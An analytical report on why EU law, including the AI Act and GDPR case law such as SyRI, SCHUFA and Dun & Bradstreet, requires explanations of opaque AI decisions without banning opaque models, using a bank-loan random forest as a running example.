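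Both readings are partly right about this refusal. The adopted Act requires some explanation of the individual decision, and a general description of the forest is not enough. But the bank can probably provide that explanation and keep the forest. In practice, Article 86 would exclude a model only if tests with altered data gave the bank nothing it could put in a letter. That might happen if a system scored people from thousands of raw card transactions and no change that a person could describe would alter the result.

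### Documentation for general-purpose models

If the provider replaced the forest with a system built on a large language model that reads applicants' bank statements, the lending system would still be high-risk and subject to all the duties above. The company that developed the underlying model would have separate duties, which apply from 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

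The European Commission's *Article 53* requires that company to keep technical documentation, give it to authorities on request, and publish a summary of the content used for training. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, the documentation covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods and data, computing power used, and known or estimated energy consumption. Developers of models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm, must also include their evaluation results and, where applicable, a description of adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

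Annex XI repeats "the relevance of the different parameters", again qualified by "as applicable". A provider could state the relevance of each of the five rows in a points table, but nobody can do this for each of the hundreds of billions of parameters a large language model can have. No item on the list requires an explanation of how the model arrives at a particular output.

Companies that build on the model receive a shorter set of information. The minimum contents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, include the model's intended tasks, its input and output formats, and the origin of its training data. The bank could not learn from any of this why the system turned down the applicant.

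A more general clause in Article 53 could help a little. It requires the developer's information to give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and to enable them to comply with their own obligations under the Act. The provider of the lending system could therefore argue that it needs any information that helps it make the output interpretable for the bank. But the clause does not mention deployers, and the bank, as the deployer, has to explain the refusal.

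The provider might receive no documentation if it chose an open-source model. Article 53 exempts developers from both sets of documentation if they release a model under a free and open licence and publish its parameters, unless the model carries systemic risk. The provider would still have to describe in its own technical file how it used the model.

Developers can rely on a code of practice, such as the 2025 code, to show that they comply with Article 53 until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard that carries a presumption of compliance) is available. A developer that follows neither an approved code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of complying. Interpretability measures in a code would therefore be only one way to meet the article's duties.

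## What lobbying records and participants' accounts reveal about the causes

Technology companies lobbied hard over the AI Act, and campaigners often blame them for its mildness, but lobbying for a change doesn't prove that a company caused it. A company is more likely to have influenced the law if it had access to the people writing it, if it made its request before the text changed, if the new wording matches that request, and if the change would not have happened anyway. The same four tests apply to governments and consumer groups.

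Two main events need explaining. The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no ban on opaque systems, and the final negotiations of 2023 removed Parliament's rule that providers must use "all technical means available" to make output interpretable. Most of the lobbying papers now public are comments on the 2021 proposal or later drafts, so they came too late to explain the first event.

### Before the proposal

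The white paper of February 2020 did not propose a ban on opaque AI either, so anything written later that year can at most explain why the Commission did not add one. In October 2020 Denmark and 13 other member states, including France, Spain and Poland, published a joint paper, *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, which favoured self-regulation, voluntary labels and technical standards. These governments had excellent access to the Commission because the Act needed the Council's approval. But six months later the Commission proposed binding requirements, so the governments did not get what they most wanted, though they may have discouraged the Commission from going further.

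Microsoft wanted the EU to rely on existing law where possible. According to Science|Business' *EU struggles to go from talk to action on artificial intelligence* (2020), the company also said that developers should be open about a system's limitations and risks, and that the law should compel them to be in high-risk uses if they did not volunteer. Article 13 now requires much the same. Microsoft was replying to a white paper that already suggested this, so it was endorsing an existing suggestion. The duty was also easy to accept, since the provider of the bank's forest can state its error rate without understanding any of its refusals.

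*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, says that companies also pressed the Commission to let providers assess their own high-risk systems. The Commission's proposal allowed this for most high-risk uses. Here the timing and wording are consistent with lobbying influence, but self-assessment is also normal in EU product law, so the Commission might have chosen it without lobbying.

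### What companies said about explainability

The fullest industry comment on interpretability came from CIPL (2021), a think tank funded by a law firm and 80 member companies. It wrote that there were "unanswered questions" about how to be meaningfully transparent about very complex systems while protecting privacy and trade secrets, and that transparency might reduce accuracy or security. Developers were experimenting with model cards, which summarise how a model was built and how it performs, but nobody had shown that these were practical on a large scale. CIPL asked policymakers to work with industry to find a balance, and did not ask for the transparency article to be deleted.

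The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2021) wrote far less on the subject. It explained in detail why providers could hardly ever meet a requirement for error-free training data, then added in one sentence that "similar problems" arose with transparency, oversight and accuracy.

The outcome more closely matches a later request. While Parliament was preparing its amendments, fourteen industry bodies urged it not to stray too far from the Commission's proposal and to consider whether new requirements were technically feasible, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*. Parliament still added its rule on technical means, but the negotiators later restored the Commission's sentence.

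This is probably the best evidence that companies influenced the law on interpretability, but it is weak. The fourteen bodies were defending the whole proposal, not Article 13 in particular. The Council had not included Parliament's rule in its own position. When two institutions disagree, the original text is an obvious compromise, so the negotiators could have returned to it without hearing from any company.

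Industry did better on source code. The Commission had proposed that authorities could obtain it where necessary. ZPP's *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021) called for trade-secret law to protect it, while DIGITALEUROPE wanted access only as "an absolute last-case resort". Article 74 of the adopted Act is close to DIGITALEUROPE's 2021 request. It lets an authority obtain the code only if the code is needed to assess compliance and tests and documents have proved insufficient. But this protects trade secrets more than it protects opaque models, because source code does not contain the patterns that a model such as a random forest learns from data.

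The Commission's own text may already have suited companies. Busuioc (2023) argues in *Reclaiming transparency* that the proposal replaced transparency with explanations that providers control and no outsider checks, and that it reinforced secrecy. Providers would benefit from this, but that does not show that they caused it.

### Lobbying over which systems the law would cover

Companies lobbied much harder over the scope of the Act than over explainability. Schyns counted 1,012 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament had recorded by mid-January 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of them, and researchers and civil society groups for about a quarter. Google had the most meetings (28), followed by the consumer organisation BEUC (18). According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023), the corporate share rose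 to 66% in 2023 and was 86% for meetings with senior Commission officials.

These figures show that there was access, but they are incomplete. Only the members steering a law through Parliament had to report their meetings. Their assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not, and neither did diplomats in the Council. The record is therefore thinnest for the Council, which took interpretation out of the main sentence of Article 13. Companies did have contacts there. Facebook told the Commission in October 2021 that it was in touch with member states. Open Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Act A Policy Prototyping Experiment* (2022) describes how a programme supported by Facebook's parent company, Meta, tested the draft's requirements in mid-2022 in partnership with two Estonian ministries.

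Industry groups lobbied against the proposed definition of AI. In European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), seven national AI associations complained that it covered almost any software. DIGITALEUROPE objected that it included basic techniques even where these raised no major concerns about "opaqueness". The Council later narrowed the definition, and the adopted Act is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people. The Act may therefore exclude a points table that bank staff drew up by hand, although it covers the forest. In this case, the lobbying may have given banks a small incentive to use a model people can follow.

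The other target was general-purpose models, such as the large language models that other companies build into their products. In a paper of July 2022, which Schyns obtained from the Commission, Google wrote that the rules on data, human oversight and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for such systems. Microsoft argued in an open letter to the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, that the developer of a general tool does not know what others will use it for. That would be just as true of a tool whose workings were easy to understand, such as spreadsheet software, whose maker cannot write instructions for every loan table its customers will make. Google's statement therefore need not be an admission that nobody could explain the models, although it sounds like one.

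The US government sent the Czechs a paper with a similar argument in September 2022. That month OpenAI also sent a seven-page paper to Commission and Council officials, three months after its staff first met Commission officials in Brussels. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published the OpenAI paper in *TIME*. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made some text and image generators high-risk, to let providers make safety updates quickly, and to exempt harmless uses such as drafting job descriptions. Perrigo reports no request about interpretability.

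Parliament left out the amendment in June 2023. "They got what they asked for," a campaigner at European Digital Rights (EDRi) told Perrigo. OpenAI had access, asked for changes in time and got wording that matched its request, but so did Google, Microsoft and the US government, and many members of Parliament already agreed with them. The documents are much stronger evidence that this group of lobbyists influenced the law's scope than that OpenAI did so alone. Perrigo calls Parliament's text the final one, although negotiations with the Council had yet to begin.

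Lobbying over scope can weaken a transparency rule without mentioning transparency, because a system that is not classed as high-risk avoids the whole set of duties. OpenAI's paper also preceded an exemption for systems that only help people decide. The bank would have wanted to use that exemption, since a loan officer signs every refusal. But the adopted exemption excludes systems that profile people, so the bank's forest model remains high-risk.

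Industry's priorities stayed much the same until the end. In June 2023, two weeks after Parliament voted on its text, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Heineken warned in an open letter that the text would harm European competitiveness. Their main complaint was about the rules for generative AI. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, made keeping the risk-based approach its first recommendation in *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023). In October, DIGITALEUROPE (2023) put the definition of AI and the scope of the law first on its list.

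### France, Germany, Italy and the arrival of ChatGPT

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* attributes their position to intense lobbying, and notes that the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had travelled to Europe to meet policymakers. The meetings show that these companies had access to policymakers, but France and Germany also had their own young developers to protect, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

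The three governments proposed codes of conduct and model cards instead of binding rules. So even the governments most opposed to regulating these models were willing to have developers document them. The adopted Act went further and made documentation a legal duty.

The dispute could have affected the interpretability requirements indirectly, by using up time and goodwill in the final negotiations. Parliament's team may have given up its rule on technical means to save its rules on foundation models. Such a trade would be ordinary, but no participant has described one in the published accounts, so this is a guess.

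ChatGPT had less influence on the shift from bans to documentation and transparency duties than its fame suggests. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, a week before the Council adopted its position. By then the Council had been rewriting Article 13 for more than a year, and it had introduced general-purpose AI into its drafts in November 2021. Parliament wrote its strictest rule on interpretable output six months after the release, so the sudden popularity of a very opaque system did not persuade its members to ask for less.

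### What governments thought was possible

Seventeen governments commented on the Commission's proposal in the autumn of 2021, and *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) sets out their remarks beside each article. Several objected to the requirement that overseers "fully understand" a high-risk system. Spain wrote that this "could be impossible" and suggested "adequately". Denmark thought providers would struggle to design for full understanding, which also depends on the overseer's competence. Finland asked what "fully understand" meant.

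A year later the Council deleted "fully". Spain and Denmark, both Council members, had objected to the word beforehand and got it removed, so theirs is the best-documented influence on the Act's language about understanding. But the word would probably have disappeared without them, because Parliament replaced it with "sufficiently" in its own amendments.

Other comments pointed the other way:

- Spain wanted high-risk systems to inform users about the "rules, instructions and mechanisms" behind their outputs.
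- Portugal wanted the Act to encourage explanation techniques, and to encourage users to test whether the explanations made sense to different groups of people.
- One government wanted users to be able to explain decisions to the people affected, which is close to the right that Parliament added in 2023.

In separate comments to the Council of the EU, Portugal proposed extending the transparency rules to automated decisions about credit, benefits and insurance, while the Czech Republic suggested removing credit scoring from the high-risk list because banks already had many obligations. Parliament later proposed a right to an explanation under the Act, which loan applicants would not have had if the Czech suggestion had been adopted.

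These governments doubted only that a person could understand a system completely. None of them wrote that explanation methods in general were too immature to require. Gabriele Mazzini, the proposal's lead author, was among the Commission researchers who described the weaknesses of explanation techniques in 2023, two years after the proposal. He and others at the Commission may well have already had such doubts in 2021, especially as the white paper had treated interpretability as a subject for research, but no official's statement from the time confirms it.

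Legislators do not always wait for methods to mature. Brian Christian, who writes about AI, told Science|Business that company lawyers had complained that the General Data Protection Regulation required explanations that were not scientifically possible. The EU went ahead, and in Christian's words gave companies "two years notice on a major research problem". Lawmakers could also have planned for methods to improve. In its *Stance on the proposal for a regulation laying down harmonised rules*, the research institute KInIT suggested keeping the transparency duties in step with the technology through delegated acts, which let the Commission update details of a law without a full legislative process.

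### The product-safety template

The Act is modelled on the EU's existing rules for products such as toys, machines and radios. DIGITALEUROPE explained in 2021 that a law of this kind sets essential requirements, which standards bodies turn into harmonised standards. Most companies check their own products, and authorities step in only if something goes wrong.

A toy manufacturer, for example, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration that the toy meets the requirements, attaches the CE mark and keeps the file for ten years. The provider of the forest must do the same. CIPL called the proposal "largely an instrument of product law". Once the Commission had chosen this template, documentation duties followed almost automatically, whether or not anyone lobbied for them.

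Companies complained about the documentation. DIGITALEUROPE warned of high costs and paperwork, and argued that a CE mark and a declaration of conformity often made little sense for software. DIGITALEUROPE and CIPL both liked other parts of the template, particularly the reliance on standards, but a law written to industry's wishes would probably have required less documentation.

The product-safety template allows bans. EU toy law forbids certain chemicals, and an AI law could likewise make interpretability a condition of sale. Parliament came close to doing so in 2023 while keeping the template. But a standards body needs something to measure. It can specify how to calculate the forest's 6% error rate, but there is no agreed test for when a model becomes understandable. DIGITALEUROPE predicted that several requirements would be extremely hard to turn into standards. If the Commission expected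 the same, immature methods and the product-safety template would both have led it to favour documentation and testing.

Lake makes a broader version of this argument, attributing the gap between the 2020 consultation and the Act to the demands of lawmaking rather than capture by lobbyists. Language about innovation and growth, which businesses might be expected to favour, took up a smaller share of the Act than of the white paper, while language about regulation and oversight grew. This is only weak evidence against the idea that companies dictated the text, because any law contains more about procedures than a policy paper does, and a company can win a valuable exemption without adding language about innovation.

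Product law also helps explain why the proposal gave the bank's applicant so little. It regulates the companies that make and sell a product and the authorities that check it. The applicant neither made the model nor uses it, so she has no obvious place in the scheme, and a right for her had to be added.

### What civil society asked for

BEUC was one of the groups that wanted a right to an explanation. Its *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021) asked for consumers to have a clear explanation of how an AI system affecting them works, and a right to object to important algorithmic decisions. Parliament adopted a right to an explanation in 2023, and BEUC's *AI Act* (2023) defended it during the negotiations with the Council. BEUC had good access to Parliament, made its request two years earlier and got broadly matching wording, so its claim to have influenced the law is at least as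 strong as OpenAI's. But Parliament already wanted people to have reasons for such decisions in 2017, so it might have added the right without BEUC.

Most of the bans that civil society groups sought were on particular uses of AI. BEUC wanted to prohibit private companies from identifying people remotely in public spaces, and to prohibit almost all emotion recognition. EDRi's *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021) draws partly on its earlier paper *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*. When Parliament voted in June 2023, Ursula Pachl of BEUC called the bans on facial recognition in public and on social scoring by businesses "essential", according to Fortune's *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch* (2023). She also welcomed the right to be told about high-risk systems.

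BEUC proposed banning AI whose scientific validity nobody had proven. This was its one proposed ban based on a system's quality rather than its use, but it would not have banned opacity itself. A random forest that makes predictions about loans might pass despite being opaque, because the provider can test it on loans that were not in its training data. A five-row table supposed to reveal people's honesty from their handwriting would fail, even if it were easy to follow.

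In September 2023, more than sixty organisations, including Amnesty International, criticised the "opaque and unaccountable deployment" of AI by public authorities. Their remedy, as the title of Agence Europe's *AI Act, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments of AI* indicates, was to make authorities assess the effects on fundamental rights. *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks* (Fenner, 2026) contrasts traditional digital-rights organisations with newer, US-based groups that mainly wanted the Act to reduce existential and systemic risks.

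The trade union that called for a ban on unexplainable software in 2020 therefore seems to have had few allies among the most active groups. This lack of support may matter as much as anything companies did, because their lobbyists had little reason to fight a ban on opaque systems when the leading consumer and digital-rights organisations were campaigning for other things.

### Which causes are documented

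| Possible cause | What documents establish | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | They asked for a narrower scope, limits on access to source code and lighter rules for general-purpose models, and got part of what they wanted | That they brought down Parliament's rule on technical means |
| Governments | Spain and Denmark objected to "fully understand", and the Council then deleted "fully" | Why the Council removed interpretation from the main sentence of Article 13 |
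| Immature methods | Governments and industry doubted that some requirements were feasible | That such doubts kept a ban out of the 2021 proposal |
| Product-safety law | The Act uses the template's files, checks and marks | That the Commission would have considered a ban under a different template |
| Civil society's priorities | Leading groups sought bans on uses, and BEUC sought explanations | That a campaign against opaque systems would have succeeded |

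The template and the lack of demand explain the missing ban in the 2021 proposal more convincingly than lobbying does. Both predated the Commission's text, and together they would probably have produced a law without a ban even if no company had lobbied.

The removal of Parliament's rule in 2023 is harder to explain. Companies wanted new requirements to be feasible, the Council had not asked for this one, and the negotiators were short of time. Any of these could have been reason enough to remove it. The negotiators met in private, and the published records contain no company's request to delete that particular rule and no participant's account of why it was removed.

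## Court rulings that did restrict opaque systems

In June 2018, twenty months before the white paper, the French Constitutional Council limited what public authorities may decide by algorithm alone. Italian and Dutch courts and the European Court of Justice (CJEU) also set limits between 2019 and 2025. Some of these courts ruled out particular kinds of system for particular decisions, but none banned opaque systems in general.

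### Algorithms that change their own rules

The French case concerned a new data-protection law. One provision let public authorities make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone, as long as the algorithm used no sensitive data, people could appeal, and the authority told them about the algorithm. A group of senators asked the Council to strike the provision down. They argued that self-learning software can revise the rules it applies, so an authority might not know which rules had produced its decision.

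The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the provision, but only on a narrow interpretation. The authority must set the rules and criteria in advance. It must also keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled her case. The Conseil concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation cannot be the sole basis of a decision about an individual.

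The Conseil constitutionnel also ruled that an authority cannot rely on an algorithm alone if disclosing how it works would reveal a protected secret. It required any official who hears an appeal to decide without relying solely on the algorithm.

French law already treated public algorithms as administrative documents that anyone could request, under a 2016 act described in *France* (2026). Forteza (2018), the member of parliament steering the bill through the National Assembly, added the duty to explain in January 2018 through *Amendement n° CL237*. The judges then worked out which systems could not meet this demanding rule.

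The limit covers only decisions that public authorities base entirely on an algorithm. An authority can avoid it by having an official take part in each decision, even if the official adds little. The French ombudsman, Défenseur des droits (2025), reports continuing doubts about how much people contribute to decisions described as "partially automated", and about the explanations the authorities give. Some complaints concerned Affelnet, an online procedure for allocating school places.

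The CJEU reached a similar result in 2022 in a case about airline passenger data. An EU directive requires airlines to send booking data to a national unit, which looks for passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The unit may compare the data with police databases or with "pre-determined criteria" that describe suspicious behaviour. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's passenger data law, and the country's Constitutional Court asked the CJEU whether the directive respected fundamental rights.

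The CJEU (2022) upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. In its view, criteria are not "pre-determined" if a machine-learning system can change them or their weights without human intervention or review, so the units may not use such systems.

The Court also objected to the opacity of AI. The directive requires staff to review every match individually, but with AI, the Court wrote, "it might be impossible to understand the reason why" a program had flagged someone. Staff would then have nothing to review, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective remedy, in particular the chance to show that the result was discriminatory.

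Of the passages discussed here, this one comes closest to treating opacity itself as a reason to exclude a system. But it is a supporting argument, and the judges wrote that AI "might" be impossible to understand without examining any particular program. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, calls the limit on self-learning algorithms especially important.

The Court also said that the authorities need not show a passenger the criteria during the administrative procedure, but that she must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work so that she can decide whether to go to court. If she sues, the judges must be able to examine both the criteria and the programs. She must be able to examine them too, unless State security is at stake.

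The French and EU rulings both target systems that change their own rules, and such systems are not always opaque. Applied to the models from the loan example, the difference looks like this:

| Model | Can a person follow it? | Does it change its own rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Points table set by hand | Yes | No |
| Points table that software adjusts every night | Yes | Yes |
| Forest trained once and then fixed | No | No |
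| Forest that retrains itself every night | No | Yes |

Neither self-adjusting model could screen passengers or be the sole basis of a French administrative decision unless a person reviewed its changes. This applies even to the points table, which anyone can read after it has been adjusted. The fixed forest is harder to classify. If staff approved it once and left it unchanged, it would satisfy the CJEU's wording on "pre-determined" criteria. But a passenger still could not learn from it why 1,620 of its trees had voted to flag her, so the Court's argument about remedies counts against it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, describes the exact scope of the prohibition as debatable and says it is clear only that the Court insists on meaningful human involvement.

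In France, an authority that used the fixed forest to refuse housing aid, for example, would have to explain the refusal in detail. It might do so by testing altered applications, as the bank can, but the Council did not consider whether an after-the-fact explanation is detailed enough.

### Secret models in Italy and the Netherlands

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled twice in 2019 on the education ministry's use of software to assign teachers to posts. In its judgment of 8 April, the court accepted that the state may automate such decisions but treated the algorithm as an administrative act in digital form. Desantis (2019) explains in *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A* that the rule inside the software must therefore be knowable. Judges must be able to check whether it is logical and reasonable, as they would with a rule an official had written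 on paper.

Italy's Council of State confirmed in December 2019 that automated decisions are permissible and added requirements taken from European data-protection law. Maglione (2020), in *La Pubblica Amministrazione “al varco” dell’Industria 4.0*, describes a line of Italian cases in which judges first gave people access to an algorithm, then rejected algorithmic decisions because administration was a human activity, and finally accepted them again with "reinforced transparency" as the remedy for opacity. In 2022, a regional court in Campania likewise did not seriously question the use of algorithms but insisted on human control of the procedure, according to Sforna (2023) in *Le garanzie di conoscibilità degli algoritmi*.

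These rulings suit software that applies rules somebody wrote, as the ministry's program for placing teachers apparently did. The ministry could publish such a rule, and a teacher could check it against her own case. A learned forest contains no single such rule. It is "knowable" if people only need to be able to obtain its 3,000 trees, but not if they must be able to follow how it reached a particular result. The Italian judges were concerned with reviewing the logic of a decision, which favours the stricter meaning. That meaning would exclude many opaque systems from Italian public administration.

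The Dutch case is the only one of these in which judges stopped a system already in use. SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or risk indication system) combined data from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. On 5 February 2020, two weeks before the white paper came out, The Hague District Court (2020) found that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

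The government had refused to give meaningful information about how SyRI drew conclusions from personal data. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide the risk model, and that without this information people under suspicion could hardly challenge a decision to investigate them. According to a United Nations rapporteur's statement, reproduced in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts*, the judges also saw a risk of discrimination and knew too little about the system to rule it out.

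The state lost because it kept the model secret and the law contained too few safeguards. The judges did not have to find that SyRI was too complicated to understand. A five-row points table would have raised the same problem if the government had refused to show it to them. The ruling does not prevent the state from using an opaque model that it discloses fully. Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case, reports that the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

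### The explanation that moved into a recital

The main law binding private companies is the General Data Protection Regulation. In the draft the European Parliament voted for in 2014, the article on profiling included a right to human assessment and to an explanation of the decision reached after that assessment. In the regulation adopted in 2016, Article 22(3) kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, but the explanation moved to Recital 71.

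Scholars disagreed about what this change meant. The Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi (who later sat on the Commission's expert group) argued in 2017 that the regulation contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions. Legislators had considered putting one in an article but put it in a recital instead. The researchers took "meaningful information about the logic involved" to mean a general description of the system, which a company could write before making any decisions.

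Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if the person receiving it can use it. The regulation lets people contest automated decisions, which they can hardly do without knowing the reasons.

Wachter and her colleagues had the stronger argument from the drafting history, but Selbst and Powles had the stronger one from the law's purpose, which the CJEU often weighs heavily. *Legal and Technical Feasibility of the GDPR's Quest for Explanation* describes that purpose as letting people understand the reasons for a decision and preventing discriminatory or otherwise unlawful decisions.

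### When a score counts as a decision

The right to contest in Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies could try to avoid it by pointing to a human who signed off at the end. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving a poor report on her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held about her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

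In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency, SCHUFA, would not owe the applicant, OQ, an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because banks generally do not know how the agency calculates its scores.

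The AI Act has a similar gap between the provider's duties and the bank's. The CJEU closed the one in data protection law by making the company that calculates the score responsible for it.

The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. This is the nearest thing to a general ban in any of these rulings, but it restricts automation rather than opacity, so it covers a computer that applies the points table as well as the forest.

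The exceptions may also leave much of the industry unaffected. The German court doubted whether Germany's scoring law met the conditions for an exception, and the CJEU left the question to German judges, as the law firm Noerr points out in *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*.

The ruling does not directly settle the case of the loan applicant whose bank runs its own random forest, because no outside agency is involved. But if loan officers follow the forest's vote in nearly every case, she can argue that the vote is the real decision and the officer's signature is a formality. If that argument succeeds, she would have the rights in the data-protection regulation and would not need Article 86 of the AI Act.

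### What counts as a meaningful explanation

The leading case on what an explanation must contain arose when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that, despite the refusal, suggested very good credit.

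An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency owed CK more information, but the agency supplied nothing further, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment. CK sued again. The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also list the scores it had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

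In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU found that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and its result. The Court based this right on Article 15, which refers to "meaningful information", and used Recital 71 only to interpret that article. The ruling is therefore compatible with the principle that recitals do not bind, and it broadly confirmed Selbst and Powles's view. The Court held that the information is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

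The judges also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the regulation use words for "useful", and the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant". The English and German terms can refer to both how intelligible and how valuable the information is. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to be both relevant and easy to understand.

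The expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Applied to the bank's forest, the ruling has roughly these consequences:

| What the bank tells the applicant | Probable result |
|---|---|
| It sends her all 3,000 trees | Not enough, because she cannot understand them |
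| It says the forest is too complex to explain | Not enough, because complexity does not remove the duty |
| It names the data it used and says that €140 less in repayments would have changed the result | Probably enough |
| It gives reasons taken from a simpler imitation of the forest | Doubtful if the imitation works differently |
| It says the forest is a trade secret | A court or data-protection authority decides what she may see |

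The third answer follows the Court's own suggestion that a national judge could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The ruling therefore allows a company to keep an opaque model. But the €140 figure alone might not be enough, because the applicant must also be able to understand which of her data the bank used.

The imitation is riskier because the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and an imitation may reach its results differently from the forest. The Court did not discuss imitations, but CK's case shows why "actually" matters. The agency's account of equal weighting was simple enough to understand, but it apparently did not describe the assessment that lost her the contract.

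Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU rejected that rule, because a member state may not decide the balance between secrecy and access in advance for every case. A company that claims a trade secret must hand the information to the court or the data-protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

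This procedure works well for a secret formula that a judge can read. It helps less with the forest of 3,000 decision trees, because a judge who receives them in confidence will understand little more than the applicant does and will probably need an expert to run tests.

The Court ruled that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining a result, but it did not have to decide what happens if the company cannot do so. A company that cannot explain its results would breach the regulation for as long as it kept making such decisions, and data-protection authorities can prohibit unlawful processing. An unexplainable scoring model could therefore become unlawful to use, although no article of the regulation mentions opaque models.

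### Why judges could refuse

Because a court considers one use at a time, the CJEU could exclude self-learning systems from passenger screening without considering the effects on hospitals, banks or film recommendations. A legislator drafting a ban for all high-risk uses would have had to consider all of these. The judges also did not have to weigh accuracy as a legislator would, and their passage on self-learning systems contains no estimate of how many more criminals such a system might catch.

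A ban was hard to draft without a definition of interpretability, but judges did not need one. They asked whether a person could still use an existing right, such as the right to an effective remedy, which is easier to judge than whether a model is "explainable". The Hague court could rule against SyRI without knowing how complex it was, because people under suspicion could not defend themselves.

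The French, Italian, Dutch and passenger cases challenged either a state's system or an EU law giving powers to states. A government that interferes with private life has to show that the interference is necessary and proportionate, so its case is weaker if it cannot or will not explain how its system works. A bank has no such general duty to loan applicants. Accordingly, in the two credit cases, the Court placed conditions on automated scoring and required explanations, but did not exclude any type of model.

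The restrictions also came partly from legislators. The CJEU relied on the word "pre-determined" in a directive adopted in 2016, before the debate about banning black boxes began, and the French Council relied on Forteza's amendment. Both courts upheld the laws in front of them, so they were not imposing a ban that politicians had refused. They mostly enforced existing promises of review and explanation, and excluded systems that would have made those promises worthless.

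Relying on courts is slow and requires someone willing to sue. OQ complained to the data-protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK won her first judgment in 2019, but after the CJEU ruled in February 2025, the court in Vienna still had to decide what the agency must tell her about a €10 phone contract.

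## What experiments show about interpretable models and explanations

The European Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining a credit score, but it did not have to decide whether every company can comply. People who wanted to ban opaque systems had not settled that question either. A ban would cost a bank little if simple models predict defaults as well as complicated ones. A duty to explain helps applicants only if the explanations are accurate and people can act on them. Researchers have tested each of these conditions.

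### What a lender loses with a simple model

In the best-known comparison, from Rudin's 2018 paper, a list of three if-then rules using only a defendant's age, sex and number of past offences predicted rearrest in Florida about as well as COMPAS did with its 130 or more entries. COMPAS is secret but probably not opaque, so this result shows that a short model can match a long one, but not, by itself, that it can match a forest of 3,000 trees.

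According to Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin expects that simple models can often match complex ones because the data behind loan decisions, criminal risk scores and many healthcare predictions are noisy. Suppose 1,000 past borrowers had almost the same file as a new applicant, and 300 of them defaulted because they later fell ill or lost their jobs. Nothing in the files distinguishes those 300 from the rest, so a more complex model can only fit coincidences that will not recur among new applicants. Rudin and her collaborators have proved that, under very general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data contain noise.

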